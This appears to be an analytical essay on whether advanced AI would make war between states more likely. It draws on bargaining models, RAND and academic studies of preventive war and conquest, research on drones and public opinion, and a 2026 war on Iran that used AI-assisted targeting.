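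Leaders also have to be sure that they cannot wait. Suppose a rival thinks it has a 36 percent chance of being dominated, which would lose it 100, and an attack today would certainly prevent this but lose it 30. The rival could instead wait a year and attack only if the threat proves real, though the later attack might fail. If that attack would have an even chance of success, waiting loses 0.36 × (30 + 0.5 × 100) = 28.8 on average, so the rival waits. If the chance would be only 40 percent, waiting loses 32.4, so the rival attacks today. A rival may therefore tolerate even a serious threat if a later attack would still be likely enough to succeed.

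These requirements are demanding, which is the best reason to think such a war is unlikely. But they are requirements about beliefs, which can change quickly. Import AI concludes from the RAND work that the more persuasively experts tell governments that AI will transform the balance of power, the more reason governments have to consider an attack. Keeping governments ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then learn the truth suddenly in a crisis.

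Mazarr finds little sign of such beliefs in either capital so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which spreading and using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would need testing and new products would need factories, so no single moment would give either side complete dominance. If this is right, the power shift in the ten-period example is far more sudden than a real one would be. But Mazarr acknowledges that governments may not see the change as gradual while it is happening.

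Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The bargaining model can explain this. Once one state has AGI and its rivals are catching up, the leader's relative power is about to fall. The leader also knows from experience what the technology can do, while a lagging state has to rely on a forecast. Most writers on sabotage assume that the lagging state attacks, so they may overlook the more likely attacker.

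### Whether a slow or a fast transition is safer

Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Faster development that rivals could see would shorten the time in which they might misjudge each other.

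Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If so, the uncertain period is already short, and governments may not have time to adapt. The superpowers needed years of diplomacy, military contacts and strategic thinking to make nuclear deterrence fairly stable, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that feared a disarming strike might then attack first on incomplete information.

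Brundage also argues that racing makes AI less safe. Companies that once held back new models for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks to test them. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. A government could therefore win the race with a system it did not fully control.

Kreps and Brundage worry about different causes of war. Kreps is mainly concerned with private information, which visible progress would reduce. Brundage's preventive war comes from a commitment problem, which visibility can make worse. A lagging state that can see its rival is about to pull far ahead no longer has to guess whether power will shift. For this reason, Patell and Guest argue that a rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain.

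A fast, visible race is safest when the rivals are nearly level, because each can see that the other is not about to dominate it, and most dangerous when one is clearly ahead. Brundage has the stronger case on preventive war, because rapid change is among the conditions RAND considers most dangerous. But going slowly helps only if governments use the time. A temporary pause could make matters worse if some states kept working in secret, or if everyone stockpiled chips and raced harder when it ended.

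### Whether reassurance arrives before the shift in power

AI could give one state a decisive advantage, but it could also help rivals inspect each other, find acceptable terms and eventually enforce treaties. Much of this dispute is about which would happen first. Rivals can settle before power shifts if the tools for agreement are ready and trusted by then, but tools that arrive after one state has gained the advantage are too late to help the other.

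Trust between governments will probably grow more slowly than their military power. One government can pursue a military advantage alone, but an inspection system is useful only when at least two governments have tested it and believe its results. Even if AI designed such a system in a week, governments could take years to trust it. The leading state also has less reason to sign an arms control agreement as its lead grows.

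But the first agreements may not need advanced AI. Brundage notes that a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that large training clusters need a lot of electricity and construction that others can observe. Inspectors could start with the chips and clusters, and governments could announce major model releases in advance and exchange visits to research sites. He also wants far more research on audits that reveal violations without revealing secrets.

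The first agreement also does not have to last forever. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may accept a temporary guarantee if it expects to catch up or gain some other advantage before the guarantee expires. As a precedent for restraint, they point out that the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

How much time remains depends on the size of a lead and the speed of progress. A six-month lead matters little if AI improves at a steady pace. But if AI made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader could make what was previously five years' worth of progress in the six months before its rival got the same speedup. Just before the speedup, the lead would still be six months, so governments might be falsely reassured.

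Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make their own societies harder to disrupt. Each country would hide, spread out and protect its AI infrastructure so that a first strike would achieve little. Under a related strategy that RAND calls "AGI Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

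This conflicts directly with MAIM. Delaney notes that for sabotage to work, data centres should be in remote places and have less than the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening and disable a project without killing many people. Resisting sabotage means hardening data centres and spreading training across many sites. Mazarr's approach is safer if leaders do not expect domination. If they do, strong protection may leave them only harsher forms of attack. Announcing the protection in advance could also start a war, because the rival in the waiting example attacks today if it learns that an attack next year is less likely to work.

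### Signs that would show which side is right

An agreement that let inspectors count chips or examine large data centres would be the clearest sign that reassurance was outpacing the power shift. General promises are weaker evidence. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but the agreement gave neither side a way to check the other's AI. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) called Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 an opportunity to put meaningful limits in place. The same month, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on AI in national security. Such proposals would be much stronger evidence if either government accepted inspections that its own military disliked.

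An official threat against data centres would be harder to interpret, because supporters of MAIM could welcome it as a warning that deters a race, while Mazarr would see it as a step towards war. If the threatened state then slowed its AI development or offered inspections, the threat would have worked as MAIM predicts, but if it moved its computing underground and sped up development, the critics would have the better case.

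To judge how urgent the problem is, analysts should measure both how many months separate the best American and Chinese systems and how much AI speeds up each country's research. The case for a preventive attack would weaken if the gap stayed small as research accelerated and strengthen if it widened, especially if leaders began to describe losing the race as a threat to national survival. If the RAND judgement about monopolies is right, any talk of using force would probably come mainly from the leading country.

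A preventive war over AI might also appear to have another cause. On one interpretation of 1914, German leaders wanted a war before Russia grew stronger but made sure that Russia mobilised first. A government that feared its rival's AI could similarly let a crisis over Taiwan escalate. Delaney expects attacks on American data centres to seem less extreme once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Historians would then have to judge whether the government would have compromised over Taiwan if it had not expected to fall behind in AI.

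## Whether conquest would pay again

A state that fears none of its rivals might still attack one for profit. Many scholars think conquering a rich country stopped being profitable in the twentieth century. The optimistic case depends partly on this view being right, because if conquest were still profitable, conquerors would have more to take in a world that AI had made rich.

### Why conquest stopped paying

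For most of history, land produced most wealth, so a ruler who took land also took the wealth. In a modern economy, most income comes from skilled work, and skilled people can flee, refuse to cooperate or do their jobs badly. Around 1990, several scholars, including the economist Carl Kaysen, concluded that this change had made conquest much less attractive. In a later comment for Boston Review, Kaysen agreed that over roughly half a century the balance of risk and reward had turned against wars that major powers fight for power and wealth, but he did not think the end of such wars would end all war.

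*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) adds that companies now spread their production across many countries. Its example is Nike, which kept its management and research in Oregon and made all its products abroad, so an invader who took either Oregon or the factories would get only part of the business. Few companies go that far, but in 1992 multinationals sold about $7 trillion of goods and services through their international production, compared with $3 trillion of trade between unrelated firms.

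Brooks also explains why an occupier would gain less than it hoped from an economy built on knowledge, even if nobody resisted. An occupier can ship grain and machines home but not a whole workforce, and many machines are worth little without the people who know how to run them. Such an economy also needs investors to back risky ideas, but they would hold back because a conqueror who faces no elections or courts in the occupied country cannot convincingly promise to let them keep their profits. This commitment problem resembles those that cause wars, but it reduces the gains from conquest.

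Brooks thinks none of these reasons is decisive alone, and he applies them only to the most advanced economies. He gives limited weight to flight because a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders.

Other states may add to the conqueror's losses by imposing sanctions, arming the resistance or refusing to recognise the new borders.

### What ruthless occupiers have extracted

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) challenged the view that modern populations make occupation unprofitable. Liberman examined German occupations in both world wars, the occupation of Germany's Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and make industrial societies produce for them. Modern life can even help an occupier, because people who no longer grow their own food have to work or starve, and cameras and computer records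 make dissidents easier to find. Liberman cautiously estimated that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

France under Nazi occupation is the most striking case. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, report these payments to Germany:

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
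|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Germany occupied France from 1940 to 1944, though for only part of the first and last years. Adjusted for inflation, France's payments to Germany came to 111 percent of what France produced in 1939, not counting what Germany seized without compensation. After its defeat by Prussia in 1871, France had paid about 25 percent of a year's output.

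Germany described France's payments as occupation costs, but it demanded more than it could at first spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. It also conscripted 649,000 French civilians to work in its factories. In *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, White attributes the steady flow of resources to collaboration by the remaining French elite and the passivity of most of the population.

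Even so, Germany got less from its empire than the empire's size would suggest. VoxEU's *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe* reports that the occupied economies together were about twice as large as Germany's but covered less than 30 percent of German war spending. If Germany had drawn on them as heavily as on itself, they would have covered two-thirds. The French economy also shrank quickly under the burden, which left less to take later.

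Brooks objects that the countries an invader manages to occupy are often those least inclined to resist. Britain, which Germany never invaded, might have been much harder to exploit than France. He also finds Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, unconvincing. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but a 1988 report estimated that it was subsidizing its Eastern European allies by $17 billion a year.

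Liberman leaves out the cost of the fighting and of retaliation by other states, and he accepts that conquest usually does not pay once these are included. He has good evidence for the narrower claim that a ruthless occupier can, for a few years, take a large share of what an industrial country produces if enough of its people cooperate.

### When machines do the work

AI could remove a conqueror's need for the cooperation of the people it conquers. At present, most of the value in an economy comes from people, who are hard to steal or control. The United States could probably defeat Mexico's army, but an occupation would destroy much of what Mexicans produce, and the United States would lose an important trading partner.

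If AGI did nearly all the work, wages would fall towards the price of running a machine that did the same job. Most income would go to the owners of land, energy and equipment. An invader could take these without the population's consent and install its own AI systems to run them. Losing the trade would not hurt the invader either, since it would own the things it used to buy.

Suppose a country's total income is 100. An occupier can take 20 percent of the income from labour, 50 percent of the income from capital (machines, buildings and software) and 90 percent of the income from natural resources. The table shows what the occupier gets before and after automation.

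| Source of income | Income before | Taken before | Income after | Taken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 60 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Capital | 30 | 15 | 70 | 35 |
| Resources | 10 | 9 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 100 | 58.5 |

The occupier's yield rises by more than half, although the country is no richer. If holding the country costs 25 in both cases, profit triples from 11 to 33.5.

The population would also be in much greater danger. An occupier that depends on workers has to keep them alive and reasonably willing to work. Without that dependence, it would have no economic reason to feed them and might find it cheaper to drive them out or kill them than to police them.

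The threatened state could still avoid war by making concessions, but bargaining can fail with less overconfidence when the yield is larger. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, bargaining over a yield of 36 fails only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 1.56. For a yield of 58.5, the limit is about 1.34.

Handing over energy and computing equipment would also help the rival build more AI and then make larger demands, as Finland feared Stalin would if it gave him the islands.

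Some economies already resemble the automated one in the example. Oil exporters, for instance, earn much of their income from a resource that few workers extract. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) argue in *Productive Pacifists* that states that depend on land rents, the income from owning land and what lies beneath it, keep a stronger economic motive for conquest than states that live by producing things. If AI moved income from work to land and energy everywhere, more governments might acquire that motive.

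But oil exporters also count against the argument. An invader could extract their wealth without much help from the population, and several have weak armies, yet powerful states have rarely tried to conquer them in recent decades. The difficulty of exploiting people therefore cannot be the only thing that protects these countries.

### What the conqueror gives up

Part of the explanation may be that the soldiers, machines and money used for conquest could have been put to work at home. A more productive state needs fewer of these resources to win a war, but each would have produced more in civilian work. Higher productivity could therefore make conquest more or less profitable, depending on whether innovation mainly improves military or civilian production.

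Suppose a conquest is worth 100 and requires 60 units of assets, each of which would produce 1 at home. The conqueror gives up 60 in home production, for a net gain of 40. The table shows how innovation changes that gain.

| Civilian productivity | Military productivity | Assets needed | Output given up | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 times higher | 2 times higher | 30 | 120 | −20 |
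| 4 times higher | 4 times higher | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 times higher | 4 times higher | 15 | 30 | 70 |

Since at least 1950, most investment in innovation has gone to civilian uses. On this account, growth has made conquest less profitable even where wealth is easy to extract.

The oil and gas of the Persian Gulf are a demanding test, because few targets for conquest are more tempting. Political scientists have used the costs of comparable wars to estimate upper and lower bounds on what the United States and Iraq, which differ widely in productivity, could each gain by conquering them. Higher productivity reduces the assets a conqueror needs, but it raises the value of the lost civilian output by more. The difference is large enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's highly productive states. This may help explain why Iraq, and not a richer state, invaded Kuwait in 1990, though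 scholars dispute Iraq's motives.

AI could change the result because it may weaken the distinction between civilian and military innovation. A better washing machine doesn't help an army, but software that guides warehouse robots or plans deliveries may also guide drones or plan a division's supplies. Military productivity could then rise almost as fast as civilian productivity, even if companies aimed nearly all their research at ordinary customers. In the table, equal rises leave the profit unchanged. AI would then make conquest more attractive, because it would make the prize easier to extract without the rise in lost output that has offset such gains since 1950.

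AI may reduce the cost of occupation more than the cost of battle. Policing a hostile population takes a great deal of labour, which is expensive in a rich country. AI systems that monitored cameras, read messages and directed patrol robots would replace much of that labour. Liberman's 1996 point about computer records would then apply much more strongly.

The target's productivity also matters, because if its defences improve as fast as the attacker's forces, the attacker needs as many assets as before. The most tempting targets would therefore be countries with plenty of energy or minerals and little military AI. Great powers do not fit that description, but two of them might want the same country, and either might go to war to stop the other from taking it.

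### Growing at home instead

Fast growth at home is another reason not to conquer. Suppose a state would earn 12 percent a year on the money it spends seizing a territory. That is better than a 5 percent return on investment at home, but if AI raises the return at home to 20 percent, the state would earn more by building its own factories, which it can do without fighting.

This comparison assumes that the territory's income stays the same. If an AI economy needs more and more energy and minerals, income from the territory might grow by 10 percent a year. Its total return would then be about 22 percent, and conquest would again be slightly more profitable. Rapid growth discourages conquest only if it raises the return on new investment by more than it raises the income from scarce land.

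The danger of conquest for profit might be greatest after the first rush of AI-driven growth. Early on, a large country would have unused sites for power stations and data centres, so it could expand without taking anyone else's. Once it had filled the best sites, further investment at home would return less, while its neighbours' land would become more valuable.

A state that ran short of energy or land could still buy energy, lease land or expand into places where nobody lives. The sea floor, for example, has minerals, geothermal heat and cold water for cooling computers. States might quarrel over such places too, but they would not have to conquer anyone to use them.

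### What the loser could destroy

In the extraction example, most of an automated economy's income goes to capital, but the owners of that capital may be able to keep an invader from using it. They could destroy the chips, erase the software or build equipment that stops working without regular authorization from a remote server.

The occupier in the example takes half the income from capital. If destruction cut that share to less than about 18 percent, the occupier would get less from the automated economy than it got from the old one. With no income from capital, it would get only 23.5, mostly from resources.

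A beaten government might not order the destruction of its data centres. In 1940 French leaders saw collaboration as a lesser evil than a violent seizure of the country's resources. A government in that position might leave its data centres running in return for food and mild treatment. Automatic destruction would remove that choice and make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin the country without a war.

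Occupied France could expect Germany to leave it something, if only because starving people cannot work. If an occupier no longer needed workers, a population that expected to receive nothing would have little reason to preserve the machines. Such an occupier might therefore face the most determined sabotage, unless it could convince the survivors that they would receive a share.

Defenders would also gain less protection from destroying their own equipment if AI made equipment cheap to replace. An invader that could quickly build its own chips and robots would want the country's land, minerals and energy, which the defenders cannot destroy. Software, by contrast, gives little reason to invade, because a spy can copy it without holding territory.

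None of this matters much if the target can answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, so the likely victims are states that lack them.

### What states have seized since 1945

Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after the Second World War, but states kept taking small pieces of land. The political scientist Dan Altman collected data on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war, a method called a *fait accompli*. Many wars since 1945 have begun because a state misjudged how the other side would react to such a seizure.

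States that seize small areas increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, because taking them is less likely to provoke a war. AI could raise the value of such places, for example deserts suited to solar power or remote deposits of metals that chips require. Seizures of small, lightly defended areas have not declined since 1945, so states that took these places would be continuing an existing practice.

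In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that the material value of land largely fails to explain past seizures of territory, and they suspect that military officers' ambitions often lie behind them. If AI made conquest profitable again, it would therefore strengthen a motive that has recently been weak.

Scholars disagree about why large conquests declined. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) credits a norm against taking other states' territory. For example, the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders alone. Altman's data fit this explanation poorly, because such a norm should have reduced small seizures too. He thinks large conquests declined because states became more reluctant to risk war. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (2024), O'Mahoney also doubts that a norm about territory is a sufficient explanation,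 noting that peace treaties and declarations of war have declined along with conquest, and that other states often refuse to recognise the results of wars as legal.

If conquest became profitable, how much protection remained would depend on which side of this disagreement is right. A norm might restrain a government that could gain by breaking it, at least for a while. Fear of war would restrain it only as long as war looked costly, and cheap autonomous forces could change that.

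The norm against conquest may already be weakening. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, calls it a crumbling pillar of the order established in 1945. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, trace the ban on aggressive war to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and argue that President Trump's threats to take territory by force undermine that ban.

### What Russia has gained and paid in Ukraine

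Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an attempt to capture an entire country, which RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes as an outlier among recent violations of the norm against conquest. It also warns that other powers may be more tempted to start wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other states recognise the transfer.

By late 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea and the parts of the Donbas region it had controlled since 2014. This territory includes farms, coal mines and a land route to Crimea. But the siege of Mariupol wrecked the city's large steelworks before Russia took them. In March 2022 Russian troops captured Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia. It stopped supplying electricity that September, and its reactors were still shut down three years later.

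Western estimates put the number of Russian soldiers killed or wounded at more than a million by mid-2025. Russia also lost most of its European gas market, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The occupied land would have to earn Russia a surplus of $10 billion a year for 30 years to match the frozen reserves alone, though Russia may eventually recover some of that money.

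The conquest has almost certainly failed as an investment so far. This is weaker evidence about future conquest than it appears, because Russia's leaders expected a short war and had aims other than profit. They might have accepted the losses even if they had foreseen them. The power station is more relevant to the argument about AI, because an automated economy would depend on assets of this kind and the station needs few workers for its size. Russia captured it largely intact but got no electricity from it for years, because the station needed safe power lines, cooling water and an end to the fighting nearby.

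### Measurements that would settle the matter

The argument that AI would make conquest pay again depends on a steep fall in labour's share of income, like the fall from 60 to 5 per cent in the example. If people kept earning half of all income, an occupier would still need most of them to cooperate. Economists already estimate labour's share for most countries. To test the argument, they would also have to measure how much of the remaining income goes to land, minerals and energy, which an invader can hold, and how much goes to equipment, which the defenders can wreck.

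Studies of captured factories and power stations could replace the guess that an occupier takes half of the income from capital. Researchers could compare what each site produced in the year before capture with what it produced one and five years later, after subtracting what the occupier spent on guards and repairs. Data centres have rarely been captured, so a company could shut down one of its own and ask an outside team with different software to restart it. If the team succeeded within days, threats to disable such equipment would deter few invaders.

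To see whether AI is making conquest cheaper, analysts could track the cost of similar civilian and military tasks. If AI made it four times cheaper to deliver a parcel but only twice as cheap to supply a unit under fire, a state that diverted assets to war would give up more than before. If the cost of the military task fell faster, the trend since 1950 would have reversed. For occupation, analysts could similarly track how many soldiers and police are needed per thousand residents of an occupied area.

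Researchers could use Altman's data to test whether states were acting on the new incentives, by comparing disputed areas that have valuable energy or minerals with equally remote and lightly defended areas that do not. If AI is making conquest profitable, seizures should become more common in the resource-rich areas first, and states should begin to hold and develop the land they take instead of seizing it only to assert a claim.

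## Whether automated armies would make leaders readier to fight

A war can lose a country more than it gains and still appeal to the leader who orders it, if other people bear the losses. The optimistic arguments mostly depend on war continuing to cause heavy losses and on the people who choose it feeling them. Armies of machines could weaken both assumptions, because fewer of the attacker's own people would die.

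Lindsay argues that AI can change at once each side's power to win, the losses war would bring, what each side demands, and how uncertain both sides are about these three things. These changes can work against each other. A visibly stronger army may win concessions without a fight, but if an army's strength depends on surprise, its rival will not know to concede. Lindsay therefore thinks AI's net effect on war is undetermined, but two of his mechanisms suggest that cheap machines would make war more likely.

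### Cheaper war leaves less room for a deal

Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and war costs each of them 10. Both prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60 to fighting. If machines replace soldiers and the cost falls to 2 each, this range shrinks to 48–52. They would then fight if each overestimated its own chance of winning by 3 percentage points, whereas at the original cost they could still reach a deal if each overestimated it by 9.

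When war brings smaller losses, smaller shifts in power also become dangerous. In the two-period example of preventive war, B could prevent an attack by making concessions as long as A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to no lower than 0.4. If each side's losses from war were 2 instead of 10, A would attack if its chance was going to fall below 0.56.

Each state still has a reason to automate. If only A cuts its cost to 2, the range becomes 48–60, so A can hold out for better terms. B then has the same reason to automate, and once it does, both are in the narrow range. Jackson and Morelli find a similar incentive when countries choose leaders. When payments can prevent war, at least one of two countries will choose a leader biased towards war, because such a leader can extract more from the other side.

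The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks only if each side's machines spare it more losses than the enemy's machines inflict. Lindsay notes that AI also makes it easier to inflict losses, which could widen the range. He considers war without losses very unlikely, since both sides in Ukraine have used drones to wear each other down.

### Machines are a poor signal of resolve

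In the earlier trade example, a government proved it was serious by suspending trade at a loss of 30, because a bluffing government valued the concession at only 20. Sending machines worth 5 would prove nothing, because a bluffing government would do that too.

Sending machines to fight may make a government look less determined. Its rival cannot tell whether it chose them because they work best or because it could not bear to lose soldiers. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) concludes that fighting with few soldiers at risk reveals little about what either side is willing to endure, so wars would become more frequent but less decisive. He recalls that the deaths of 18 Americans in Somalia persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu. Destroying machines, by contrast, only makes their owner buy more, so an enemy has a reason to attack people instead.

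A government could show resolve by stationing soldiers among its machines, but that would risk the lives the machines were meant to save.

### When leaders do not pay for the war

The danger is greater if the leader gains more from war than the country does. Jackson and Morelli define political bias as the leader's share of the gains divided by the leader's share of the losses. Their model shows how much lowering the cost of war matters in that case.

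In this example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes 20 from the loser, and the war also destroys some of each country's wealth. The table shows when a leader wants war, and when an unbiased neighbour can no longer prevent it with an enforceable payment.

| Wealth the war destroys in each country | Leader wants war if bias exceeds | Most the neighbour will pay for peace | Payment fails if bias exceeds |
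|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Cheaper war makes more leaders want to fight, and it also reduces what their neighbours will pay to stop them.

Automation could raise a leader's bias. Jackson and Morelli point out that a democratic leader who fears losing office after a defeat may have a bias below 1, and so be more cautious than the country as a whole. If voters mainly punish leaders for dead soldiers, replacing soldiers with machines would remove much of this fear. A dictator may not worry about voters but does need soldiers to obey, and soldiers can desert or mutiny. Taxpayers can also restrain a leader by resisting paying for a long war, but this check would weaken if the government could pay for its army from automated industries it owned.

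Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, argue that the same interests and norms that are supposed to make democracies peaceful also make unmanned weapons especially attractive to them. Relying on such weapons may make democracies more prone to war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) adds that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian leaders would find it harder to learn what was happening. It recommends that armies keep a significant human presence in combat. That presence might make leaders hesitate to fight, but a government would struggle to explain to soldiers' families why it had sent people when machines could have gone.

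### Public support when no soldiers are at risk

In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. If that relationship were causal, using machines to cut casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 would preserve about 15 points of support for a war. But casualties accumulate as a war drags on, so some of the decline may reflect impatience. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued that Americans tolerate more deaths when they expect to win.

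Experiments can separate the effect of risk to soldiers from the effect of a war's length. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and randomly gave each person one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied in weapon (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and purpose (fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile state, stopping mass killing or protecting a foreign government). The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

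People supported drone strikes more than ground troops for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killing. But the differences were small. Average support stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and using drones instead of troops changed support by about as much as the usual gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

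Even this small effect may be an overestimate. People who read that leaders have chosen drones may assume the mission is unusually dangerous for troops, so they end up comparing two different missions. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three new experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. Support no longer differed between drone strikes and ground troops.

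The evidence from other scenarios is also mixed. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* reports that American and Indian respondents were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into a contested area. But a government may send a drone just to patrol or watch, which is a different decision from starting a war. Together, these experiments suggest that automation would weaken the restraint of public opinion only slightly. They do not measure whether a leader would feel freer to act before the public had formed an opinion.

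### Where the violence goes instead

The American drone campaign in Pakistan provides some support for Gartzke's prediction that weaker enemies will turn on civilians. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes killing militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. They think the strikes drove militants into cities, where the government was stronger and civilians were easier to attack. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, which makes revenge a less likely explanation.

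*The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* used cloud and rain to isolate the effect of the strikes, since bad weather interferes with drones. It reports that strikes in North Waziristan caused a large short-term rise in suicide attacks across Pakistan. However, *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* reports that the area the drone programme targeted had 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month, where there had been about 21 a month the year before. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive?* compared countries from 2001 to 2019, by which time eighteen had armed drones, and found significantly less terrorism where governments had acquired them. All three findings can be true if militants moved their attacks elsewhere but this did not always offset the local reduction.

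Gartzke imagines a war between two equal states that both fight with machines. One destroys the other's robot army, but the loser can still refuse the stronger state's demands and build a new army. Saddam Hussein likewise did not give up Kuwait when the American-led coalition bombed Iraq in 1991. To win, the stronger state has to destroy its enemy's factories or hurt its people, so a war that at first destroyed only machines would then ruin industry and kill civilians.

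This argument is the best reply to the claim that automation makes war cheap, but it restrains only leaders who think beyond the first battle. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that many wars begin with a theory of how to win quickly, often based on new technology. In 2003 the Bush administration hoped precision weapons would win the war in Iraq quickly. It soon overthrew Saddam Hussein, but the war went on for years. AI could encourage the same mistake by seeming to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start.

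### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the AI-enabled Maven Smart System helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 in a month. Khamenei's son took over, and the government survived.

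Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, reported a preliminary peace deal in June, but the deal did not end the confrontation. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Two assessments of the war disagree about who is winning, but neither describes a quick American victory. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, wrote in July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace, while The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Iran is losing in the long run.

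The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames an old faith in strategic bombing, which also failed to win the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He says the US Air Force hopes AI will eventually let it hit 1,000 targets an hour. In the opening weeks it hit about 500 a day, which left just under three minutes to consider each one. On the first day a strike killed 150 people at a school, 120 of them children. Arquilla attributes this to old data that nobody had checked against recent satellite images. He thinks AI helps more when it guides drones that support troops, as in Ukraine.

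By mid-June the Iran war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026). Iran also struck AI infrastructure in the Gulf states (*The Iran War*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. Trump therefore did suffer politically, but only months after he had decided to go to war.

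The war is good evidence that fast, AI-aided targeting does not guarantee victory. It is weaker evidence that AI makes leaders readier to fight, because the same government might have attacked without Maven. People still approved the strikes, so this was not yet a war between automated armies.

### Whether AI advice would restrain rash leaders

Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes will bring victory. A different kind of system could do so before an attack, for example by estimating the chance that the enemy's government would survive or that a blockade would follow. A leader who expected an easy war would then have to explain why the estimate was wrong.

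Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, expect governments to soon use AI in deciding whether to go to war, because it can analyse huge amounts of data and predict what adversaries will do. But they warn that people tend to defer to computers, and that leaders may treat a system as if it could share the blame. A mistaken forecast of easy victory could therefore help a reckless leader win over doubtful colleagues, while a forecast of disaster helps only if the leader listens. To restrain a leader who wants war, the forecasts would also have to reach people who could stop it, such as legislators.

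Erskine and Miller also describe how war could begin without a leader choosing it. If each side let autonomous vessels or aircraft defend themselves, an encounter between them could escalate before anyone intervened. Leaders' caution would then matter mainly when they decided how much freedom to give the machines.

### Why great powers may behave differently

Most of the evidence on drones comes from unequal conflicts. Neither the militants in Pakistan nor the targets in the fictional scenarios about Yemen could bomb American cities. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that existing experiments rely almost entirely on American respondents and often involve "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

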